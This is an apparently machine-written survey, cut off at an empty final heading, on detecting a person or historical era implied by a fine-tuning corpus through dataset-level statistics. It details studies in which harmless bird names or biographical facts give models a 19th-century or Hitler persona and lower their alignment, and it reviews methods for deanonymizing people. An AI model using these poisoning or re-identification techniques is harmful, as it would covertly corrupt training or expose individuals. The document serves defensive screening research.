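# Dataset-level statistics for detecting an identity or era implied by a fine-tuning corpus

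## How can a dataset imply a person or a period that no single example reveals?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with the response they want. These pairs make up the fine-tuning corpus. AI companies fine-tune a text predictor to turn it into an assistant, and their customers fine-tune the assistant for a trade or a house style.

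Training on each pair adjusts the model's weights to make the response slightly more probable after the prompt. These adjustments also change how the model answers questions that are not in the corpus. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) calls these changes side effects. In one of the paper's examples, a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after release, to have made the model more dishonest.

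Some side effects of fine-tuning change the model's persona, meaning who it seems to be and when it seems to live. A chat assistant normally answers as a present-day AI system. Researchers have built small corpora of individually harmless examples that, when used for fine-tuning, make a model answer as a particular historical figure or as somebody living in the 1800s. No single example names the figure or the century, and a reader can infer them only by considering many examples together.

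The usual safety check on training data, per-example screening, can miss a person or period that only the whole dataset implies. A classifier scores each example alone, for instance for toxicity or dangerous instructions, and the developer removes the examples that score badly. The alternative is to compute statistics over the whole corpus before training on it.

### Old bird names and a dictator's biography

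Betley and colleagues assembled the standard bird-name corpus in 2025, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reuses it. Each prompt asks for a kind of bird, and each response is one of 208 American bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". Training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these pairs gave it a broad 19th-century persona. For example, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions that the trained model gave the number of US states as 38. The country had 38 states from 1876 to 1889 but 26 when Audubon's book came out, so the model picked up the century from the names but not the year of the book.

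The effect is much weaker in open-weight models. Clarke and colleagues trained two small ones, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, on 600 old-name examples in which every request opened with the name Michael. At most 10% of the answers to Michael showed a 19th-century persona. Adding names from the same book that are still in use raised that share severalfold.

The other standard case is a biography. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers about Adolf Hitler, all true and harmless, on subjects such as his birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. One answer gives the speaker's birthplace as Austria, near the German border, which is true of many people. The researchers then asked the model for its name, its town and year of birth, and its parents' names. After two passes through the data, 71% of the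 answers identified the model as Hitler, rising to 99% after five passes.

The same facts also work when placed in a prompt, without training. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, about six facts were enough for half of the answers to match Hitler. The model's average alignment score on unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100, although none of the facts was an ethical or political statement.

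Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, extended the prompt version to 44 personas, including fictional villains and harmless cultural icons. They describe each fact as innocuous alone and say the signal emerges only as facts accumulate. A control experiment in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) supports that description. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B with facts about one historical figure shifted an internal measure of truth in favour of falsehoods that the figure would have believed. Facts shuffled in from other people did not reproduce the shift, so it depended on the facts all belonging to the same person, which is a property of the set.

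### Scoring an example and scoring a dataset

A fine-tuning corpus is a set D = {x₁, x₂, …, xₙ}, where each x is one prompt with its response. A per-example score s(x) assigns a number to each example, and screening removes any example whose score exceeds a threshold τ. A dataset-level statistic T(D) is calculated from many examples together, and no single example determines its value.

No choice of τ separates the biography from ordinary data. Imagine 90 ordinary corpora, each an interview with a different person, where the first contains x₁, the second x₂, and so on through the biography's 90 facts. Such corpora are easy to construct because each fact is true of many people. Since s depends only on the example, x₁ gets the same score in the interview as in the biography, and a threshold that removes it from one removes it from the other. If the developer raises τ until the filter removes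 nothing from the 90 interviews, it removes nothing from the biography either. A better classifier would not help, because this holds for any s that scores each example separately.

This argument doesn't apply to counting the examples that score above τ or averaging s over the corpus, but both are already dataset-level statistics. Whether they work depends on what s measures. A harm score is close to zero for an answer about favourite music, and so is the average of 90 such scores. A score that is even slightly higher on average for examples from the identity or era being detected is far more useful. Suppose s measures how old-fashioned an example looks, its values follow a bell curve, and examples from an old-fashioned writer score on average 0.15 standard deviations higher than examples from a modern one. The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a random problematic case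 scores higher than a random acceptable one, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC is 0.54 for single examples, which is nearly useless, but about 0.94 for averages over 208 independent examples.

The bird names support the argument less well than the biography does. A name that nobody has used for a century is rare in modern text, so a per-example score for archaic vocabulary could catch many of the 208. Ye and colleagues write that an auditor would flag a bare list of bird names on sight. But someone would first have to think of checking for archaic vocabulary, and a filter for harmful content is unlikely to flag the name of a hawk. The archaism filter would also remove old names from legitimate material, such as questions about the history of ornithology.

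### How weak evidence adds up

A dataset can reveal what no single example does because the evidence from its examples multiplies. Suppose the implied author, the person a reader would infer had written the whole corpus, is either a 19th-century writer or a modern one. An example's likelihood ratio is its probability under the 19th-century hypothesis divided by its probability under the modern one. If that ratio is only 1.1 for every example, one example would move an undecided reader from 50% to about 52% confidence in the 19th-century writer, which is too small a change to justify removing the example.

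If the examples are independent given the author, their ratios multiply. For 208 examples the joint ratio is 1.1²⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁸. Even a reader who began with odds of a million to one against a 19th-century writer would end at about 400 to one in favour, and would pass the even point at the 145th example. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log LR(D) = Σ log [ P(xᵢ | 19th-century writer) / P(xᵢ | modern writer) ]

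This sum is a dataset-level statistic. When both hypotheses are fully specified, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test has a higher detection rate at the same false positive rate. The practical difficulty is that someone must write down both hypotheses beforehand, and a statistic designed to detect a 19th-century setting will not detect a dictator's identity.

The figure of 1.1 is an illustration, and real examples can provide much stronger evidence. Six facts brought Llama to the halfway point. As a rough estimate, if the model began at odds of a million to one against being Hitler, and the facts counted equally and independently, each fact multiplied the odds in favor by ten.

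The weak assumption here is that the examples are independent, meaning that once the author's period is known, one example gives no further information about the next. The 208 names badly violate this assumption because they all come from one book. A modern person copying entries out of Audubon would produce the same list as a 19th-century naturalist. A careful reader can tell from the first dozen names that the source is old, and the other 196 add little evidence about whether the author is from the same period. Clarke and colleagues also needed more examples than there were names, so they paired each name with several paraphrases of the request. A second request for the same bird adds almost no evidence about the dataset's author.

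If every pair of examples has correlation ρ, then n examples provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, the 208 examples are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and a corpus of any size is equivalent to at most 20.

Language models may also discount repeated evidence. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) models a language model's belief about the structure behind its prompt, with evidence that grows more slowly than the number of examples N. The log-odds are b + γN^(1−α), where b is the initial log-odds (negative if the structure starts out unlikely), γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the discount. The belief tips when the log-odds cross zero, at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). The table applies both corrections to the bird-name arithmetic, with the first example worth 1.1 throughout and values of ρ and α chosen for illustration.

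| Examples | Joint ratio, independent | Joint ratio, ρ = 0.05 | Joint ratio, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 117 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| 100 | about 14,000 | 5.0 | 44 |
| 208 | about 400,000,000 | 5.7 | about 900 |

Evidence still accumulates in every column, but a modest correlation between examples reduces the total from overwhelming to suggestive. A screen that multiplies likelihood ratios as if examples were independent will be badly overconfident, even on innocent corpora, because ordinary datasets also tend to come from a single source.

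### Why would a model take on the persona?

Researchers disagree about why training on a corpus that implies an author should push a model to take on that author's role, rather than just infer who the author is. Much of the debate concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, list facts that imply a persona among the innocuous data that can also produce it. They call the cause contested and note that each explanation rests on a different mix of data, models and training methods, so the explanations can't be tested against one another.

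Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose that training selects a persona. In predicting human writing, a model learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters. The assistant that users talk to is one such character, and the model starts fine-tuning with a spread of hypotheses about what that character is like. As *the persona selection model* states it, each training pair is evidence: hypotheses under which the assistant would give that response to that prompt gain weight, and the others lose it. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

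P(persona | D) ∝ P(persona) × Π P(responseᵢ | promptᵢ, persona)

The product on the right is the same as in the bird-name calculation. A person who calls a bird by its 1838 name is more likely to live in the 19th century, so each pair makes that hypothesis slightly more probable. A character from the 19th century will also give the wrong number of states. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour this explains, and they do not assume that a single persona stays the same in every context.

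Berczi and colleagues add a reason why a model might adopt a whole persona instead of learning 90 separate small corrections. The single hypothesis that the speaker is Hitler accounts for all 90 answers, while each correction needs its own justification. They suggest that prompting and fine-tuning change the same underlying belief. Their curves fit that idea, since the share of Hitler answers rises in an S-shape as facts are added. The bird names fit it less well, because putting up to 90 of them in a prompt produced essentially no change of persona. They take this to mean that bird names do not point to a persona the model already knows well. Yet fine-tuning on the full list does give GPT-4.1 a 19th-century persona, so either 90 names are too few or prompting and training differ more than the theory allows.

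Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that ordinary generalisation from the training data is enough to explain emergent misalignment, without invoking personas. They averaged the original model's internal activations on the training prompts into one central point, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from it. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that point drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, against −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. When they rewrote advice in the training data as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the effect fell by about half on average. They conclude that format alone can greatly change the strength of the effect.

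Their direct test against the persona account compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with models that were only instructed to act evil. Harmfulness fell with distance in the fine-tuned models (−0.75 on average over four models) but showed almost no average trend in the instructed ones (−0.08). However, the second average combines large values of opposite sign, from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. An instruction in a prompt may also be a poor substitute for a persona acquired in training. Marks and colleagues expect the persona to vary with context, so a graded effect does not refute their account.

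The dispute remains open for implied identities and eras because Li and colleagues did not train on data that implied either. Their account can be tested on a model trained on bird names. If it is right, the model should give 19th-century answers most often to questions about animals and least often to questions about, say, computing. If the persona account is right, the model should answer as a person of that century would have, however far the question is from birds.

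### What a corpus implies and what a model adopts

A screen can be used to estimate what the corpus implies about its author, which depends only on the text and on what a well-informed reader knows. Or it can be used to predict whether training will make a given model adopt the implied persona, which also depends on the model and the training run. The bird names imply the 19th century whichever model is trained on them, but GPT-4.1 adopted the persona and the small open models mostly did not. The share of matching answers rose from 71% after two passes over the biography to 99% after five, although the text implied Hitler just as strongly both times.

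How widely a learned habit or persona spreads also depends on other details of training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models to pick up habits such as mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 fixed opening instructions. Habits learned under an instruction close to the model's default character, such as "You are a helpful assistant", spread widely to other contexts, while those learned under a more distant instruction tended to appear only with that instruction. The correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), an unsafe persona spread more readily beyond its training domain when training changed only early layers of the network than when it changed only later ones, a choice that can't be determined from the corpus.

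A model can also adopt a persona only partly. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical personas. The models then gave the persona's identity 98% of the time, which is the figure that matters to a developer worried about what users will read. The models' internal measure of truth hardly changed. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, falsehoods that the persona would have believed rose by only 0.05, compared with 0.28 for historical falsehoods in an emergently misaligned version of the same model.

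Whether a screen's flag counts as an error depends on which of the two questions the screen is meant to answer. If a screen flags the bird-name corpus, but training Qwen3-8B on it changes the model's answers little, the flag is a false alarm about the model even though it is correct about the text.

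## How can facts scattered across examples be linked to one person?

To detect a corpus like the Hitler biography before training, a screen has to collect the facts from all the examples and check whether a known person matches all of them. The parts for such a screen already exist. Computational linguists have long studied how to tell when two passages are about the same person, and privacy researchers have measured how often a language model can name the writer of an anonymous text. But nobody appears to have published a test of either method on this kind of fine-tuning data, so any estimate of how well the screen would work has to come from results on related tasks.

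### From answers to candidates

A harmless example would be a corpus of first-person answers about Isaac Newton's life that never mention his name, his books' titles or gravity. In one answer, the speaker says his father died before he was born. In others, he says he studied at Cambridge, never married, or lost money on shares in old age.

The screen first extracts each fact as an attribute with a value, such as "marriage: never". It also needs to record the exact words behind the value, whom the fact concerns, and whether the fact is asserted, denied or only planned, as the software in *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) does. That software works out what outsiders could infer about a person or company from public documents. It groups copies of the same announcement so that they count as one piece of evidence. Paraphrases of one question, like those in the bird-name data, need to be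 grouped in the same way.

The screen then checks whether each fact is about the speaker. In a fine-tuning example, "you" in the prompt and "I" in the response usually both refer to the character that the model is learning to play, but responses also mention other people. For example, Newton might say, "A friend who had sailed to St Helena to map the southern stars paid to have my book printed." The friend is Edmond Halley, so if the screen attributes both the voyage and the book to the speaker, the combined facts will match no real person.

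The screen next groups facts that could be about the same person. If the corpus has a single speaker, all the first-person facts go into one group. Grouping is the hardest part of the procedure when there are many speakers. The screen then looks up each group in a knowledge base of people and their attributes, such as Wikidata, and retrieves the people who fit. Finally, it scores how much the evidence concentrates on one candidate.

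### Linking mentions when there is no name

Co-reference resolution groups mentions, which are stretches of text, that refer to the same person or thing. In "Newton went home when the university closed, and he stayed there for most of two years", "Newton" and "he" are mentions of the same man. Linking them is within-document co-reference. Cross-document co-reference links mentions in separate texts, which for a fine-tuning corpus means separate examples. Research on it goes back at least to *Entity-Based Cross-Document Coreferencing Using the Vector Space Model* (Bagga and Baldwin, 1998). *Employing Discourse Coherence Enhancement to Improve Cross-Document Event and Entity Coreference Resolution* (Chen, Li and Zhu, 2025) points out that a rich and coherent context connects mentions within a document, an advantage that the cross-document task lacks.

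A common measure of accuracy is B-cubed, which Bagga and Baldwin also proposed in 1998. For each mention i, let Cᵢ be the group in which the system put it and Gᵢ the correct group:

precisionᵢ = |Cᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

recallᵢ = |Cᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / |Gᵢ|

B-cubed averages precision and recall over all mentions and combines the two averages into their harmonic mean, F1. The same calculation works for facts. If a corpus contains six facts about Newton and four about Halley, a system that puts all ten in one group has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.52, so its F1 is 0.68. A system that links nothing has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. On a corpus with one speaker, putting everything in one group gives a perfect score, so a developer would learn nothing from a high B-cubed score there.

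*Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results for the within-document task, from a competition on 27 datasets in 19 languages. The main score, CoNLL F1, averages B-cubed with two related measures. The best of ten systems reached 77.1 out of 100, with a B-cubed F1 of 75. The 2025 winner had scored 75.8 on an earlier version of the data. The best fine-tuned language model came within three points of the winner, after trailing by 13 the year before. Claude Haiku 4.5, which one team prompted with instructions and examples without fine-tuning, scored 46.2, below the organisers' baseline of 54.5. It is a small model from 2025, and today's best models would probably do better.

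Results for linking mentions across documents depend heavily on whether the mentions contain names. *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* (Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues, 2026) combines 12 English datasets and tests a crude rule that links two mentions whenever their main word is the same. For entities such as people and places, the rule scored 56.4 on CoNLL F1 and 59.3 on B-cubed (both out of 100). These scores are only a baseline, since the researchers have not yet run modern systems on the full collection. *Semantic Centroids and Hierarchical Density-Based Clustering for Cross-Document Software Coreference Resolution* (2026) reports B-cubed scores of 0.97 to 0.99 (out of 1) for linking mentions of software across scientific papers, where the mentions usually include the program's name.

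The Newton corpus has no such names and refers to its subject only as "I", which every other speaker also uses. A word-matching rule would link every "I" to every other, while a more careful system would have no reason to link any of them. People also find unnamed mentions hard to link. In *CADEL* (2026), a collection of Japanese administrative web pages, annotators' agreement scores were above 0.9 on co-reference groups overall, but only 0.60 to 0.79 on mentions without a name.

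The nearest precedent for applying these tools to training data is *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing a model's knowledge back to its pretraining text. It links indirect mentions such as "the hospital" to the institution's full name. It needs a fuller mention elsewhere in the same text, but a corpus that only implies an identity omits such mentions by design.

### Counting the people who fit

Without names to link, a screen can still test the facts against a list of people. Let f₁ to fₖ be the facts in one group and c a person in the knowledge base. Bayes' rule gives the probability that c is the subject:

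P(c | f₁, …, fₖ) ∝ P(c) × Π P(fⱼ | c)

The factor P(fⱼ | c) is close to 1 if the knowledge base confirms the fact for that person. If the knowledge base contradicts the fact, the factor should be small but not zero, because databases contain errors and the extraction software will misread some answers. If the knowledge base has no information about the fact for that person, the share of all people with that attribute is a reasonable value.

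The statistic for the whole corpus is the entropy of this distribution, H = −Σ P(c | f₁, …, fₖ) log₂ P(c | f₁, …, fₖ), measured in bits. It is easiest to interpret as 2ᴴ, the effective number of remaining candidates. Entropy is about 20 bits when a million people are equally likely, and zero when the person is known with certainty.

Applied to Newton, this method starts with a pool of one million people, all equally likely. Each fact is true of one in ten of them, and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a contradiction rules a candidate out completely. The first fact leaves 100,000 candidates. If the facts are independent, each further fact removes nine-tenths of those who remain, so six facts together leave about one candidate.

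Real facts about a person are correlated. Newton studied at Cambridge, taught there, wrote in Latin, belonged to the Royal Society, sat in Parliament and never married. Most of these facts point to an educated Englishman of some standing, and even the last is related, since Cambridge colleges in his day did not let their fellows marry. So somebody who fits the first fact is much more likely than average to fit the next. In the table's correlated columns, each fact after the first is true of half the remaining candidates, a figure chosen for illustration.

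| Facts | Candidates left, independent | Entropy (bits) | Candidates left, correlated | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 16.6 | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 50,000 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 25,000 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 100 | 6.6 | 12,500 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.3 | 6,250 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 3,125 | 11.6 |

Six correlated facts leave over 3,000 people, and it would take about 18 such facts to identify one person. A screen that only multiplies the facts' frequencies would wrongly estimate that six are enough. Looking up real people avoids this error because it counts those who actually fit.

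The pool also needs an entry for somebody who isn't in it. Otherwise, the probability will concentrate on whichever known person fits least badly. For this unknown person, P(fⱼ | c) is the share of people in general with the attribute. Suppose the unknown person starts with half of the probability and a million known people share the other half equally. If Newton alone fits six independent facts, each true of one person in ten, he and the unknown person are equally likely. With eight such facts, the odds are 100 to 1 in his favour. Because this comparison relies on frequencies, correlated facts inflate the odds.

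### A baseline from mixed-up people

Finding only one person who matches every fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because the match may be accidental. If six independent facts, each true of one person in ten, come from six different people, an average of one person in a population of one million will still match all six by accident. The chance of at least one such match is 63%, but it falls to 1% with eight facts. No fixed entropy threshold is right for every corpus, because the chance of an accidental match depends on how many facts there are and how common each one is.

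Researchers can measure this effect by building a null distribution, the range of scores the screen produces when the facts don't come from one person. For every attribute in the suspect corpus, they would draw a value from a different person in a reference corpus of ordinary first-person answers, so that the mixture also has one birthplace, one occupation and so on. They would run the whole procedure on the mixture, record the entropy, and repeat this with new mixtures until they had, say, 1,000 scores. If b of the mixtures have an entropy at least as low as the suspect corpus, the p-value is (b + 1) / 1,001. Sturgeon and colleagues used a similar shuffle as the control in their prompting experiment.

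Mixing facts from everybody produces combinations that fit nobody, such as a 17th-century education and an interest in video games, so a corpus by any consistent speaker would stand out against them. A stricter version mixes facts only among people of the same period and occupation, which for the Newton corpus means other Cambridge scholars of his century. If the corpus has low entropy relative to those mixtures, that is evidence that it describes one particular scholar.

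Al Ameen gives a reason to take baselines seriously. He had six systems, four of them language models, answer 128 questions about each of 16 invented companies from the companies' public documents. For 56 of the questions, no system ever gave a correct answer. Always guessing the most common answer was right in 479 of 1,842 gradable cases, and that accounted for most of every system's score. A screen that guesses Newton for an English speaker with a scientific education could look accurate for the same reason.

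### Comparing facts without comparing every pair

In a corpus with many speakers, mentions must first be grouped by person, and co-reference systems commonly do this by comparing pairs. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025), for example, describes prompting a language model to judge whether two mentions refer to the same entity, then forcing the answers to be consistent, so that if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

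Pairs work badly for facts without names. The evidence that two facts have the same subject is the likelihood ratio

P(f₁ and f₂ are both true of one person) / [P(f₁) × P(f₂)]

and this equals 1 whenever the attributes are independent across people. If one answer comes from somebody who never married and another from somebody born in December, there is no reason to think that they are the same person, or that they aren't. Correlated attributes give a ratio above 1, but two answers about teaching at Cambridge are mainly evidence of the same kind of person. The consistency rule can then make matters worse, since one false link merges everything known about two speakers.

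The evidence appears only when the screen tests many facts together against a finite list of people. Suppose that one person in a pool of a million fits eight independent facts, each true of one person in ten. A random person from the pool fits all eight with probability one in a million, whereas eight unrelated speakers would produce the same combination one time in 100 million. The combination is therefore 100 times as likely to come from one person, although any two of the facts are equally likely to come from one person or from two.

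Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation. A corpus of 10,000 examples with three facts each has 30,000 facts and about 450 million pairs. Blocking avoids most of this work by comparing only pairs that show some quickly checked sign of a match. *Focus on what matters* (2021) describes comparing every pair as intractable for cross-document co-reference, and limits the comparisons using the idea that a reader's attention restricts what a mention could plausibly refer to.

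Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used blocking to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They turned each profile and each of about 89,000 accounts into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and shortlisted the 100 nearest accounts for each profile. This reduced 88 million possible pairs to about 99,000, which a language model then examined. Shortlisting can leave out the correct account. In a separate experiment on Reddit, the correct account was among the nearest 15 for about 80% of users, so the language model could not recover the other 20%.

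Shared candidates are a better basis for blocking the Newton facts than similarity in meaning, because an answer about never marrying does not resemble one about losing money on shares. The screen looks up the people who fit each fact and compares two facts only if someone appears on both lists. Very common facts have enormous lists, so the screen should leave them out of the blocking and use them later to score the remaining candidates.

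### How well language models recognise people

A screen could also ask a language model who the speaker is instead of using the database. Several studies from 2026 measure how well language models identify real people from scattered traces.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave a model the film-rating histories of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users and a varying number of ratings from one of them, then asked which user it was. To make the match inexact, they changed half of the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. GPT-5 picked the right user 79.2% of the time from two ratings, 94.8% from four and 99.0% from eight. A hand-built algorithm was right 56% to 60% of the time from two ratings and about 98% from eight. Claude 4.5 did no better than the algorithm from two ratings, picking the right user 53.3% of the time, often because it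 left several plausible users unresolved.

The same researchers also tested a case closer to an implied identity, using search histories that AOL released in 2006. They removed histories in which users searched for their own names, then selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. A Gemini model with web access proposed identities, and the researchers could confirm ten from public evidence. In one case, no single query identified the user, but only one person in the public records matched the profession, region and affiliations together. Because the researchers chose the 40 histories for their repeated clues, the 25% confirmation rate is not an estimate for ordinary histories.

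Free text is harder to match than film ratings. Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a large film community and several smaller ones, then used a system built on language models to match the two sets. With the confidence threshold set so that 90% of its guesses were right, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In the LinkedIn experiment, increasing the pool from 1,000 to 89,000 candidate accounts reduced the share found at 90% precision only from 68.3% to 55.2%.

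Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether models could identify people from whole interviews. They generated 822 synthetic interviews about work and AI, each based on public information about a real person, and removed direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews using web search. Three open-weight models could name 15% to 28% without search. The result without search is more relevant to whether a model would recognise its own implied author during fine-tuning, when it can rely only on its memory.

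Masking names did little to hide the interview subjects. Wen and Li masked the named entities in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, and at least one model still solved 85.3% of them. The identifying detail was often an ordinary phrase, such as a job description next to a project and a time span. This is good evidence that a corpus without names can still point to one person, and that a language model can detect this.

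The models' stated confidence also helped show which names were right. Across six configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high or very high confidence. The cut-off has to suit the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was right 97% of the time at "very high" but only 44% at "high".

Models can infer personal attributes even when the task isn't to name anyone. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) had 465 people run an app that sent their contacts, calendar, current location and up to ten photos to language models. The models' inferences about the participants' private lives were often accurate. A screen could use such attributes as input to the candidate search.

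All of these studies measure the recognition of people, and none measures the screening of training data. Nearly every test case had a real person behind it, usually one with a public presence online, whereas most fine-tuning corpora imply no one in particular. Lermen and colleagues come closest to that situation by adding users who have no match in the pool. If π is the share of cases with a true match, then

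precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR]

where TPR is the share of matchable cases that the system gets right, FMR the share of them for which it names the wrong person, and FPIR the share of unmatchable cases for which it names anybody at all. Suppose these are 50%, 2% and 1%. When every case has a match, 96% of the names are right. When one case in 1,000 has a match, about 5% are. A stricter threshold can restore precision at the expense of recall: one version of the researchers' system still found about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision when only one user in 10,000 had a match.

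### People the screen would miss

A candidate search might well find some of the fictional villains that Gautam and colleagues used, because Wikidata has entries for many famous fictional characters. The clearest gap is characters invented for the corpus, who have no entry anywhere. The screen would correctly find no match among known people, but the model might still adopt the character. A developer could instead look for unusual consistency, such as the same birthplace and family in every answer, but companies also deliberately write consistent characters for legitimate products.

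Obscure people cause a similar problem, which web search partly solves. In Wen and Li's study, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash were among the five best configurations with web search but fell to 28% or less without it. Missing an obscure person may matter less, because if the model being trained has never read about them, it can learn the facts in the corpus but doesn't know any of their other opinions or habits to adopt.

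The posterior can fail completely on a composite identity. For example, a corpus might combine ten facts about Newton with ten about Gottfried Leibniz, each true of one person in ten and false of the other man. If a contradicted fact has probability 0.01 instead of zero, Newton gains a factor of ten over an unknown person for each of his own facts and loses a factor of ten for each of Leibniz's. These factors cancel, and the unknown person comes out as more probable. A screen could search for the best pair of candidates instead, but a pool of one million people contains about 500 billion pairs.

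Language models tolerate contradictions better than this formula does, though not reliably. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details in the 143 interviews with false ones, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 34.2%. Several of the reasoning models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person. That tolerance helps when a corpus describes one real person with some details changed to disguise them, but it could lead a model to name Newton confidently when half of the facts belong to somebody else.

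In a corpus with many speakers, such as customer-service conversations, coincidences can hide a real match. Conversation labels help if each speaker stays within one conversation. Without labels, the screen could count how many of the corpus's facts fit each candidate. Suppose the corpus has 3,000 facts, each true of one person in ten, and 90 of them come from Newton's life. An average candidate fits about 300 by chance, while Newton fits about 381. That is almost five standard deviations above average, but in a pool of one million people, the highest-scoring unrelated candidate would fit about as many.

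## How can dates and vocabulary show which period a corpus implies?

A screen for an implied period has far fewer candidates than a screen for an implied person. There are 33 decades from the 1700s to the 2020s, while a knowledge base can list millions of people. The evidence for a period comes from the dates that the examples mention and from words that were more common in some periods than in others. Nobody appears to have published a test of either kind of evidence on a fine-tuning corpus, but researchers have measured dating errors on web pages, biographies, short stories and Greek papyri.

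### Counting the years that a corpus mentions

A temporal tagger finds expressions of time in a text and normalises them, converting each one to a standard calendar value. Two well-known taggers, HeidelTime from Heidelberg University and SUTime from Stanford, do this with hand-written rules. Strötgen, Zell and Gertz (2013) explain in *HeidelTime* that an explicit date such as "May 1st, 2013" needs no context, but "November" lacks a year and "two weeks ago" depends on when the text was written. In news stories, HeidelTime counts from the article's date and uses the tense of the sentence to choose between last November and next November. Extra rules discard "may", "march" and "fall" when they aren't dates.

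Fine-tuning examples rarely come with a date of writing. If a developer supplies today's date, a Victorian speaker's "last year" becomes 2025, which adds a modern year to a corpus that should look old. A count of years should therefore include only those stated explicitly. According to Heidelberg University's *Temporal Tagging*, the temporal tagger HeidelTime has separate strategies for news, narratives, informal messages and scientific text. A chatbot's answers don't clearly belong to any of these categories.

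Taggers make many mistakes even on news. HeidelTime had the best English result in a 2013 competition, scoring 77.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding expressions and normalising them correctly. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to translate each expression into a short program that computes the date, because the standard behind most taggers can't represent phrases like "the past three summers". Claude 3.7 got 49% of expressions exactly right, and a much smaller model trained partly on Claude's output got 59%. Today's models would probably do better. Of 20 errors examined from the smaller model, 14 were expressions it had missed altogether. Some of the others, such as reducing "11/02/89" to 1989, wouldn't affect a count of years.

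To build a histogram, the screen counts each year once per example, so that one long chronology doesn't dominate, and groups the years by decade. Dividing by the total gives a distribution P. The same procedure on a reference corpus of ordinary answers about the same subjects gives a distribution Q. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(t) log₂ [P(t) / M(t)] + ½ Σ Q(t) log₂ [Q(t) / M(t)]

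where M(t) is the average of P(t) and Q(t). The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no decade in common. Suppose that 80% of the years in the suspect corpus fall in the 1800s and 20% in the 2000s, compared with 10% and 90% in the reference corpus. Treating each century as one group, the divergence is 0.40. A corpus that mentions only a handful of years could reach that by chance, so this screen needs a null distribution too, built from random samples of the reference corpus that are as large as the suspect corpus.

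The measure works well for comparing histograms because it stays finite when one of them has no dates from a particular decade. It gives the size of a difference but not its direction, so a corpus full of dates in the 2090s can score as high as one full of dates in the 1840s.

When a text contains explicit years, they are excellent evidence of its period. *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues* (Kumar, Lease and colleagues, 2012) estimated the midpoint of a person's life by averaging the first two dates that HeidelTime found in the person's Wikipedia biography. The median error was zero because those are usually the dates of birth and death, but the mean error was 307 years because the method failed completely on many of the other biographies. *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (2026) reviews a 2015 system that combined four kinds of evidence about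 a text's period, of which mentions of years were the most precise.

The bird-name corpus has no years at all, so the histogram is empty and there is nothing to compare.

### Estimating a decade from words

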